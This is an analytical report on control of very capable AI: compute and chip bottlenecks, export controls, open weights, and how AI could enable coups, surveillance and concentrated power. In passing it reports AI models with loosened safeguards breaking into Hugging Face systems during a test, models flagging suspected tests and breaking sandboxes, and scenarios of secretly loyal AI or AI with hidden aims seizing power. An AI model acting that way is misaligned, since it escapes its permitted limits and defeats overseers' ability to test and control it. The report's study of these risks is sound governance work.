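# Who controls very capable AI: rival national systems, open commercial access and the concentration of political power

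## What it means to control a very capable AI system

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government had lifted its restrictions by 30 June, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

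Controlling an AI system means deciding what it does and who may use it. Control matters most for very capable AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds top human experts in fields that bear on power, such as research, cyber operations, strategy and persuasion. The developers closest to building it, which train models at or near the best current level, are mostly companies in the United States and China. Researchers disagree over whether control of such models should rest with competing companies, one publicly run project or many countries.

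A working AI service needs chips, data centres to house them, a trained model, decisions about how that model behaves, a way for users to access it, and government permission. In practice, control over these is split among different parties, several of which can stop a model without having any power to direct it.

### Chips and data centres

Developers train and run their models on a hundred thousand or more specialised chips, which are known, together with the data centres that house them, as compute. Nvidia, an American chip designer, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. None of the three can make a chip alone. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured each step of the supply chain as of July 2026 and found near-monopolies at several of them. TSMC of Taiwan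 does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory, and ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need in tiny amounts.

Akimitsu argues that the threat from such a bottleneck is that the supplier will refuse to sell, since a higher price would hardly matter. An increase in an input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a 50% increase in its price would add 0.05% to the cost of the chip. But a manufacturer that cannot get gallium cannot make the chip at all. China used this kind of leverage in 2024, when it banned gallium exports to the United States.

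The United States has the same sort of power over China and uses it through export controls, which are laws that require government permission before goods, software or technology go to foreign persons. The terms change often. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved applications to sell certain chips to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. One of the conditions published in the Federal Register caps shipments to China and Macau at half the volume of the same product sold for use in the United States. China's domestic alternative is still small. The research organisation Epoch AI expects the Chinese firm Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to a summary on its *Geopolitics of AI* page.

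Epoch AI estimates that five American firms, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about a quarter to Google alone and just over 5% to all Chinese companies combined. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Using customs records and including the chips China makes for itself, Epoch AI separately estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The gap between 5% and 10% is a fair measure of how uncertain China's position is, but the American lead is very large by either estimate.

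OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic rent almost all of their AI chips from cloud companies. In December 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and Google also trains competing models. Google could in principle cut off much of Anthropic's hardware, though contracts and the loss of rental income discourage this. OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the top five developers together probably used less than half.

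### Weights, training and access

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model, even without its maker's permission. For that reason, OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own or their cloud providers' servers and sell API access. Customers send requests over the network and receive answers without getting the file, and the seller can end their access at any time.

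The developer of an open-weight model gives that power away, because anyone may download the weights and nobody can recall the copies. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the full weights for release by 27 July. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers in the file. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, the memory of about 35 H100 chips, so compute is still a barrier for most people who might want to run the model, even though the download is free.

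Chinese developers have become the leading national source of open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese organisations had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%, while unaffiliated users and international groups had more than half. Akimitsu reports a much larger Chinese lead, about 66% to 33%, in July 2026 traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Longpre and colleagues had considered OpenRouter but judged it skewed towards models that lack an API elsewhere, so the 66% is better evidence that Chinese models lead than of how large the lead is. Open models also trail the best closed ones, by an estimated six to seven months in cyber capability, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

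Training determines what a model refuses, whose instructions it puts first and how it handles requests that its makers did not foresee. Organisations in two countries do nearly all of this work. Of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68, together 90% of the total. Within each organisation, a small staff decides how the model should behave. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. It wrote in its June statement that many users had complained that the model's safeguards were too broad, but it kept them.

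Outsiders can check some of a model's behaviour. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms to test its safeguards, and together they spent thousands of hours trying to break them. These tests sample a model's behaviour and may miss a disposition that someone has deliberately hidden. That is one reason why people worried about AI-enabled coups, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately by relying on AI instead of human supporters, are concerned about control over training. Less training data is also open to inspection than before. Longpre and colleagues found that even among models on Hugging Face, the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Open weights do give more people the power to train, since anyone with the weights and some compute can further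 adjust the model's behaviour.

Access is the easiest part of control to grant and to take back. The developer ordinarily decides who has it by opening and closing accounts. On OpenRouter, at least, no single provider had even a fifth of usage in July 2026. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, raises the possibility that large AI firms will cut weaker states off from models or compute in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. Governments have also started to take part in decisions about access. Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, reported that in late June the US government was choosing which companies could use Anthropic's new models, and that OpenAI had agreed to let the government screen users of a new OpenAI model.

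### Law

A government with jurisdiction over the people or the hardware can intervene at any of these points, and the United States has tried most of them. In January 2025 it placed export controls on the weights of closed models, which Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes as new. A November 2026 rule rescinded that control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. A Malaysian data centre with American chips therefore has to know who owns its customers, or its supplier may lose the right to ship.

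The legal basis for this rule is open to doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, and had pressed Congress for a statute that would.

The chain of command is shorter in China. Segal writes that Chinese technology firms and the state do not always share the same interests, but that there is little question that the Communist Party is in charge and sets long-term strategy. Most other governments can regulate what happens on their own territory but cannot make anyone supply them with AI. Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and everyone else, to varying degrees, "dependent states".

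### Forms of development

Two questions sort out most arrangements for building AI: who may use the model, and who may command the developer.

The most open way to give people use of an AI system is to let them download it, as with Kimi K3. Other systems, such as Fable 5, are sold to the general public over a network. OpenAI's June model went to vetted customers, with the US administration screening its users. In the most closed arrangement, a developer keeps a system to itself. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July 2026 OpenAI loosened the safeguards on some of its strongest models for a test that it thought was sealed off, and the models broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Customers could not use the models with their safeguards loosened, so the test was a form of internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model for its own work.

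Command varies less than one might expect. None of the five developers whose compute Epoch AI tracks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) belongs to a government, and outright state ownership at the frontier remains a proposal. Existing arrangements mix company and state control. Anthropic's owners and managers run the company, but for part of June the US government could veto its customers. Moonshot is also a company, and on Segal's account of China it works under the Party's direction, though it is hard to tell from outside how far that extends to its day-to-day choices.

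The familiar labels of commercial, closed and state-linked development overlap. Development is closed when the developer withholds its strongest model or capabilities from outside users. A developer that sells API access and keeps its weights private is not necessarily closed, because its customers may still be using its best model. Development is state-linked when a government owns or directs the developer, or can command or veto what it does, including whom it serves. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI fitted all three labels because it sold models over a network, ran versions with fewer restrictions than those available to any customer, and let the government screen who could use a new release.

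### Balkanisation and concentration

Balkanisation is the splitting of AI into separate national or bloc systems with restricted access between them. The November 2026 rule on data centres is a step in that direction, as was China's gallium ban. Power is concentrated when a few people can make decisions for many others who have no effective way to refuse those decisions or remove the people who make them. This can happen inside every country even when AI is heavily balkanised.

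A country that can no longer count on buying a foreign model has a reason to build its own. If it succeeds, one more government or company holds a capable system, which spreads power between countries. Inside the country, however, the pressures concentrate power. Residents lose their foreign suppliers. The cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, so a small bloc may be able to pay for only one serious developer. If the state supplies the money and allocates the chips, it will probably expect to control that developer.

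Suppose one world has five equally capable blocs, each with a single controller, and another has two equal countries, each with five competing developers of the same size. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each holder's percentage share. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 10,000 divided by *n* for *n* equal holders.

| | Five blocs, one controller each | Two countries, five developers each |
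|---|---|---|
| Index between countries | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Index within each country | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Separate controllers in the world | 5 | 10 |
| Share of world capability per controller | 20% | 10% |
| Suppliers open to a resident if borders are shut | 1 | 5 |

A foreign minister might well prefer the five blocs, since no other state has more than a fifth of the world's capability, but a resident whose only supplier has cut them off would prefer the two countries.

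The present world is closer to the second column. Akimitsu counts frontier models released and finds a concentration index near 500 between developers and about 5,539 between countries for 2026, though the 2026 figure rests on only 23 models. The complete 2025 shares, 48% for China and 41% for the United States, give an index of about 4,000. National shares of compute, at 72% and 10%, give about 5,300, which is similar to the 2026 figure for models, but nearly all of it comes from one country's share.

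The advantage of the two-country world also depends on the developers being independent of their governments. If each government controlled all five of its developers, there would be two controllers instead of ten, each with half the world's capability, and residents would be no better off than in the five blocs. The number of controllers also doesn't measure accountability. A single controller whom courts can overrule and voters can dismiss concentrates less power, on the definition above, than five developers who answer to the same unremovable ruler. In June 2026 the US government had a say over the customers of two developers at once. That was well short of directing what they trained, but it means they were not two fully separate controllers.

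## How control of AI could be turned into political power

Rulers depend on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to produce what the state taxes. Any of them can refuse, resign, strike or talk to a journalist, and a leader who wants something plainly illegal has to expect that some will. If very capable AI could do their work, whoever decides how it behaves would need far fewer people to cooperate.

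A plot that needs fewer people is less likely to be stopped by a refusal. Suppose a plot needs *n* people and fails if any of them refuses, and each refuses independently with probability *p*. The chance that nobody refuses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 50 people who each have a 5% chance of refusing, this is about 8%. If AI takes over most of the jobs and the plotter has only 3 people left to persuade, it rises to about 86%, even though each person is still 5% likely to refuse.

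| Who must comply | Chance of full compliance at 1% refusal | At 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people, deciding independently | 61% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 3 people, deciding independently | 97% | 86% | 51% |
| Any number of copies of one model, acting alike | 99% | 95% | 80% |

Real soldiers don't decide independently. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher describes a theory of military coups from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most want to join whoever will win, and they judge who that will be by watching one another. A plotter who captures the radio station and announces that the generals support him may win over soldiers who dislike him, because each of them hears no objection from the rest. On this theory, a tenth of the army can be enough if the other nine tenths don't know how many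 of them disagree. Human refusals therefore come in clusters, and the probability that 50 people all comply is higher than 8%.

Copies of one AI model act much less independently than the soldiers or clerks they might replace. They have the same weights, so copies that receive the same order in the same circumstances will nearly always respond in the same way. If there is a 5% chance that training left the model disposed to refuse, there is a 95% chance that every copy complies, whether there are 50 copies or 50 million. Whoever sets that disposition faces little uncertainty, and in effect makes the decision that each soldier or clerk would otherwise have made. This uniformity could also protect a country, since if a model reliably refuses to help with a coup, every copy will refuse.

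### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed the danger in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), published by Forethought, an AI strategy institute. They focused on very capable AI that can also design weapons and control robots. They wrote that such AI was far beyond the systems available at the time, but that many researchers thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

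A developer with very capable AI would have an enormous workforce. Each copy of the AI can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an American worker works about 1,800. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one developer could command the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion workers, if AI gets as much out of a given amount of computation as the human brain does. That range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but even the low end is equal to a quarter of the roughly 20 million people who do research and development worldwide.

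The simplest danger is an AI workforce that openly obeys whoever runs the institution. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, because there will be pressure for government and military systems to follow the law. But a powerful leader could push the other way. A president, for example, could argue that military systems should obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. In one scenario, officials rush to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. The robots therefore carry out illegal orders in some circumstances, even though nobody designed them for a coup.

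It is hard to write a good rule for which orders military robots should obey. If a court and a president disagree about whether an order is legal, someone must have decided beforehand which of them the robots will follow. A human soldier can see whether parliament is still sitting, but an AI system may have only the information its operators give it, which they can falsify.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. Forethought compares the system to a spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. The AI would pursue its beneficiary's interests flexibly across many situations, which makes it more dangerous than a system that gives a single odd response to a fixed trigger. The most likely culprit is a senior executive at a leading developer, though an official, an employee or a foreign government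 could also try. If developers use AI to build its successors, a compromised system could pass the loyalty to the next generation, and eventually to systems that an army buys.

Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model without anyone noticing. Whether it stays difficult depends on how detection improves. Auditors may fail even if detection is possible in principle, because they may have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to its models.

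People could gain power by having much better AI than everyone else, even if they never build a hidden loyalty into any AI system. Forethought expects access to the best AI to narrow in two stages. First, rising costs will leave fewer developers able to compete. A developer that automates its own research may pull ahead of the rest, though how long it would stay ahead is a separate question, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security. Second, access could narrow within the leading developer. Its researchers currently need the strongest models to do their jobs. If AI replaces them, executives and senior officials may be the only people left using those models, and they have the authority to demand versions without safeguards.

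A mild form of this already exists. Anthropic considered an early version of Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities, so it restricted access to staff, some customers and partners of its choosing who used it for defence. That may well have been the safest course, but it meant a private firm decided who could protect themselves with the best available tool.

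Each danger also makes the others worse. A leader with sole access to an AI that excels at strategy could ask it how to get AI systems loyal to him into the army. An AI adviser secretly loyal to one person could serve that person well while giving their opponents bad advice.

### Routes to seizing power

Military officers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to figures that Forethought cites. Sixty soldiers were enough to depose the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Coups are very rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect the same of one another. Weapons that fully replace soldiers would remove that protection.

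The person at the top of the chain of command could order such weapons to act. Someone outside it could take control through a secret loyalty or by hacking. Hacking enough weapons at once would be more plausible if a single developer's AI had designed most of them in a rush, because they might share software and therefore weaknesses. The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI can already get into a technology company's working systems. A military network should be a harder target, though Forethought notes that armed forces are vulnerable to cyberattacks despite their precautions.

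In one of Forethought's scenarios, which involves no robots, most officers have come to consult the same AI adviser. During a crisis, a group of senior officers hacks it and has it tell everyone that their coup already has broad support in the military. As with Singh's radio station, each officer then has a reason to go along, whatever he privately thinks of the coup.

A company might instead build its own military force. In Forethought's scenario, a developer automates its research and then its factories, raises trillions of dollars, and faces a government that wants to break it up. The chief executive has the company's robots manufacture an army of tiny drones and uses it against key officials. This route is the most demanding because it requires AI far better at military research than anyone else's, large numbers of general-purpose robots, and enough secrecy to carry out the plan. Forethought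 thinks a company would more plausibly build up ordinary industrial dominance first and convert it into weapons only when challenged. Davidson acknowledged to AXRP that corporate coups have little historical precedent. The examples he could think of were "banana republics", in which a rich American company arranged a coup in a poor country.

An elected leader has an easier start. He can carry out what political scientists call an executive coup, removing the checks on his power one by one, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists and changing the law to transfer powers to his own office. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades and by 2020 was widely regarded as authoritarian. Such a leader has always needed a broad coalition of helpers, who want a justification they can accept. With AI systems that follow his instructions, he would not have to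 provide one. If he also denied comparable AI to his opponents, he could out-plan them in the courts, the legislature and the next election.

Davidson told AXRP that openly loyal AI systems would be enough on their own. A president with an obedient automated army wouldn't need brilliant advice, and he would probably use as little force as possible because he would still want to look legitimate. He could ignore a check on his power, send drones to clear the protest that followed, and dismiss the officials who objected. Each success would make it clearer to others that nobody could stop him.

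A chief executive has the best AI from the beginning but must hide its loyalty to him, perhaps for years, and a new testing method could reveal it at any time. A president has to get hold of the technology, but he can demand loyal systems in public and claim that this is how command is supposed to work. In the United States, the letter of the law might allow this. Davidson believes the Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's personal control of the military, but he isn't confident that its text would forbid a loyal robot army.

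Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up". He justified it by imagining two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, for a combined chance of 16%, and then wondered whether the total should be higher because a coup could happen by more than one route. The figure conveys how seriously he takes the danger but is too speculative to use as a measurement.

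### Losing influence without a coup

Citizens could also lose influence over their government even if every law stays in force. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares advanced AI to oil. Governments that get their revenue from natural resources instead of taxing their citizens often become less accountable to them, a pattern known as the resource curse. AI could have a similar effect in any country where it replaces most human work.

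Drago's essay *The Intelligence Curse* cites Laine's explanation that the interests of states and people have been unusually close since the industrial revolution, because a state needs things like efficient markets and good education to compete. Drago and Laine's later joint work, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, suggests that power might come to depend entirely on land, capital, resources and control over AI. Powerful people would then have less to gain from investing in everyone else.

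About half of the world's output, or roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, according to an estimate that Forethought uses. If much of that money went to AI companies instead, a government could get its revenue from a handful of firms. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work, a policy that cuts everyone's earnings by a tenth costs it 8% of its revenue. If those taxes supply only 10% of its revenue, the same policy costs it 1%. The government would then have little financial reason to avoid the policy, though it may have other reasons.

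Elections also give the powerful a reason to care about regular people. Norway found a lot of oil and remained a democracy, and Drago himself told the Limitless Podcast that the powerful won't necessarily stop caring about regular people when they lose the incentive to. The worry is more about what would protect elections in the long run. People have often defended their political rights by withholding work or taxes, but those threats have little effect on a state that doesn't need either. For this reason, Forethought counts the loss of economic dependence on people among the conditions that would make a coup easier.

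*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that nobody has to intend, whereas in Drago and Laine's account somebody powerful still benefits. Kulveit and colleagues liken this process to a scenario that Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described in 2023, in which competition pushes institutions to automate because automated ones operate faster. The same pressure then leads them to deal mainly with other automated institutions. Eventually the automated industries can sustain an economy without people. An executive who handed over decisions to keep up with rivals could lose control too.

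These gradual scenarios depend on many trends continuing in the same direction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar account, observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who hand decisions to AI may keep the right to take them back, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement, and that the loss of control becomes permanent only if those disappear. A practical test for any automated agency is therefore whether it could still do its job after switching the system off.

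### Surveillance, persuasion and lobbying

Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers in full, and Forethought expects cheap AI labour to change that. Suppose a state wants to read every message sent by a million people who each send 50 a day. An official who spends ten seconds on each message can read 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so the state would need about 17,400 officials, any of whom might refuse or leak. If AI did the reading, a few people could run the operation. Forethought adds that a government could use loyal AI systems for censorship and for targeting political opponents. This is a forecast, and Forethought gives no evidence that any government has yet done so on such a scale.

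The evidence on persuasion is much better. In 2025, Forethought thought it unclear how much of an advantage AI would have over people in political skills. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then reported four preregistered experiments (with plans published before data collection) covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised live for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

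AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from supplying a lot of information very quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to human speeds and human-length messages, experts could match it after coaching. In the final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

The study is direct evidence that AI can outdo skilled people at changing minds, although donating to a popular children's charity is very different from voting for a would-be autocrat, and most political persuasion doesn't happen in a written conversation with a willing participant. Whoever controls the AI can also hold a very large number of such conversations at once. How much political power this gives them depends on who else has the same AI. If every party can use it, their efforts may largely cancel out, but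 a party that has it and can deny it to the others could gain a great many votes.

Developers also reach the public through their products. In his interview with AXRP, Davidson said Elon Musk was altering the instructions of the chatbot Grok to promote political views that Musk likes. Davidson thinks executives will quite likely use their control of AI to increase their own influence, at least in small ways.

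A developer with a large share of the market would also have more conventional forms of influence. Forethought suggests that the developer could lobby for restrictions on its competitors, citing national security. It could also fend off restrictions on itself, since blocking a political change is often much easier than making one, and complex antitrust cases can take years. AI could do the work of its lobbyists, lawyers and campaign managers.

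An AI developer could gain power by growing much faster than the rest of the economy. If it accounted for 5% of an economy and grew by 50% a year while everything else grew by 3%, it would pass half of the economy in about eight years. Forethought mentions this possibility, which it calls outgrowing the state, but does not say how likely it is. A company that large might never need to break a law, because it could buy most of what it wanted.

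### Power over other states

A government can use AI against other countries most easily when they depend on a service that runs on its territory. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic, for instance, covered citizens of both allies and rivals. A cut-off does little harm to someone who uses a chatbot to write letters, but much more to a bank or hospital that has reorganised its work around a model. The threat of one may be enough to win a concession, though it is weaker if the service is easy to replace.

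Dependence on a foreign AI provider also lets the provider's government monitor users. If a foreign ministry uses an American model through an API to work on its negotiating position, it sends that position to a company subject to American law. Encrypting the request in transit ordinarily doesn't hide it from the company, because the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it. The company may promise not to keep or read requests, but the ministry has little way of checking.

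A government that controls access to AI can cut off a customer or read its requests, but cutting off the customer ends the monitoring and gives other customers a reason to leave. Monitoring can go on for years because the target doesn't know about it. A country that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own computers avoids both, though its model will probably be weaker and it still needs a supply of chips.

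With a large enough lead in AI, a country could gain power even over states that don't use its models. Forethought points to Britain, whose head start in the industrial revolution gave it the technology and wealth to make conquests around the world. British industrial power was spread over thousands of firms, and individual workers operated the machines, whereas a few people might control an economy that runs on AI. If such a group seized power in the leading country, it might effectively control much of the rest of the world.

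Davidson told AXRP that he expects a country to treat foreigners better if power at home is divided. Many groups in the United States believe in democracy and trade and would resist an attempt to dominate a country such as Britain. American companies also compete for foreign customers, which lowers the price other countries pay for AI. A dictator could order all of these companies to charge an extortionate rate, and countries with no other source of powerful AI would have to pay it.

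Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that developers could refuse to sell AI to countries where a coup seemed likely. Davidson thought such refusals might be normal between adversaries anyway, but worried that they would only buy time. He expects China to eventually develop powerful AI of its own and sell it to autocracies that want it. A second capable supplier weakens the first supplier's leverage, even when the first is using that leverage for a good purpose.

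### Objections

Leaders of a military coup can seize power and still be unable to govern. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson gave the example of a junta in Ghana that met such widespread discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic government. He argues that the junta needed the rest of society to cooperate, and that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refused. If AI could do the work of soldiers but not of dockers, nurses and electricians, however, a new ruler would be about as vulnerable to a general strike as the officers in Ghana were. The need for cooperation is less of an obstacle for an elected leader, who starts with legitimacy and millions of supporters.

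Software can't occupy a parliament building, but robots might, and Forethought argues that they are getting cheaper. It cites a rough estimate that the cost of operating a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to less than $1 as production grows. It concedes that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all physical tasks. Davidson thinks a plotter who controlled 10% of an automated force could succeed if the other 90% did nothing. But designers choose how the rest would respond, and if the robots had instructions to defend the legislature, seizing power with a tenth of them would be much harder.

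Armed forces are also cautious about new technology. Forethought expects competition to overcome that caution, especially if AI speeds up weapons research so much that any country that waits falls badly behind. In a crisis, the risk of a coup might seem theoretical compared with the risk of losing a war. The prediction about incentives is reasonable, but no army has yet faced the choice under those conditions. Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators remain responsible for obeying the law.

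Davidson was more hesitant about the engineering in his AXRP interview. A real force would consist of hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, and contractors and military reviewers would look for hidden weaknesses in all of it. He said it might be impossible to keep secret control over the whole force. This is a strong reason to doubt that a company could carry out a coup, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a president could, because a president can have his authority written into the systems openly.

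If AI makes someone plotting to seize power stronger, it should make his opponents stronger too. Forethought considers this a real protection, and thinks the risk is much higher if only one developer has the most capable AI. If several developers had it, each would have the expertise to inspect the others' systems, and an army could buy from more than one supplier. Rules and audits could add to that protection if they bound the people in charge. But equal access to AI doesn't give everyone equal authority. Davidson pointed out that a president's opponents can't install their own software on the government's robots. They could use AI to find out exactly what he was doing and still be unable to stop him.

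Finally, current AI is unreliable, and a plotter has only one chance. Davidson agreed that it would be very hard to get away with building a secret loyalty into the models of the time, which he described as a bit of a mess. Forethought's argument is about more capable systems, so faults in today's models don't refute it. But those faults do affect who would dare to try, because anyone planning a coup with models like those that broke into Hugging Face would have to wonder what else the models might do without permission.

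More capable AI may not remove that doubt. On AXRP, Filan suggested to Davidson that an executive who had given an AI hidden loyalties should worry that it also had hidden aims of its own. Filan argued that even a 5% chance of handing the country to an uncontrolled AI should deter someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company might have good evidence that its AI was safe, and that companies may deploy risky systems widely in any case. He accepted that a plotter would probably have to get his AI into the army faster than his competitors got theirs in, and that an executive afraid of losing control of it would hesitate. A president who believed his systems were loyal might not hesitate, and if he was wrong, his coup would make it easier for them to seize power themselves.

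## The case for competing companies that sell access

Most of the dangers in Forethought's scenarios depend on one group having much better AI than everyone else. If several developers sell API access to their best models, that gap stays small, because a court, a newspaper or an opposition party can rent roughly the same capability as a president.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains why companies might keep selling access without being forced to. Competition rewards a developer for selling better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A monopoly could promise to share its models, but it would lose little by breaking that promise, whereas a company with competitors would lose customers. Forethought published this as a rough research note and was very unsure of its overall conclusion.

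Prices in 2026 fit the argument. In April, Anthropic priced Claude Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens. By November it charged $8 and $40 for a successor, Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is a 68% cut in seven months, though some of it would probably have happened without competitors, because chips and software improve anyway.

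Customers can also switch companies without losing much. Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* reports coding benchmark scores of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 32.4% for Fable 5.1. A customer who moved from Fable 5.2 to Astra would lose 6.3 percentage points, compared with 16.7 for going back to Fable 5.1. One benchmark in an Anthropic announcement is weak evidence, but it suggests that the leading companies' current models are closer in performance to each other than to their own predecessors.

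Selling access also lets outsiders see how a model behaves. Competitors have the expertise to inspect it and a commercial reason to expose any malpractice they find. Public criticism can also change a company's behaviour. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by the computer scientist Andy Konwinski, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade answers for users who seemed to be training competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

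However, API customers see only the answers to their own requests. A secret loyalty that took effect only inside a defence ministry might never show up in an ordinary account. Testing may also be getting harder. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 flagged suspected tests more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

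Finally, a developer that sells abroad risks losing revenue if it mistreats foreigners. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the users of its cyber models. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. This gives customers leverage, but mostly when they act together. If a developer earned 40% of its revenue abroad, split equally among twenty countries, it would lose 40% if they all left but only 2% if one did, and that one country may well suffer more than the company.

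### Open Global Investment

Customers can switch to another AI developer, but they have no vote on what a developer builds. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that people and governments worldwide should be able to gain that vote by investing. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, commonly means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. In his model, one or more corporations develop AGI, anyone may invest in them, and their home country's government regulates them but promises not to seize them.

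Bostrom thinks the present system is roughly like this. His paper is therefore partly an argument for leaving companies in charge when others call for nationalisation.

In the one-company version, which Bostrom calls OGI-1, a single listed firm leads the field with government help. The government could subsidise the firm, keep advanced chips from its competitors and waive antitrust law so that the firm could buy those competitors. In the several-company version, OGI-N, no firm gets this treatment, and the result is closer to today's market. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two. He thinks competition is the better default if AGI resembles earlier technologies, because it brings faster progress and lower prices. But if the main danger is a superintelligent system with the wrong goals, the leading developer may need to pause for safety work, which is hard to do with competitors close behind.

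The argument from competition applies only to OGI-N. Under OGI-1, customers have no other company to switch to, so only shareholders and the government could restrain the company.

Foreign shareholding is meant to change the incentives of powerful people. A foreign government that owns part of the leading company gains when the company succeeds, so it has a little less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. Wealthy investors at home and abroad would resist a seizure of the company because they would lose money. Pension funds, charities and governments could hold shares for people too poor to buy their own. Bostrom would encourage even strategic rivals to invest, perhaps with each country limited to 20% of the company.

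The host government would keep considerable power. It could block a dangerous product, vet technical staff, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. But it would give up the power to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Regulators may be too slow for fast-moving AI, so Bostrom suggests that officials could meet the company regularly or work inside it, and that the government and the company could even form a public-private partnership.

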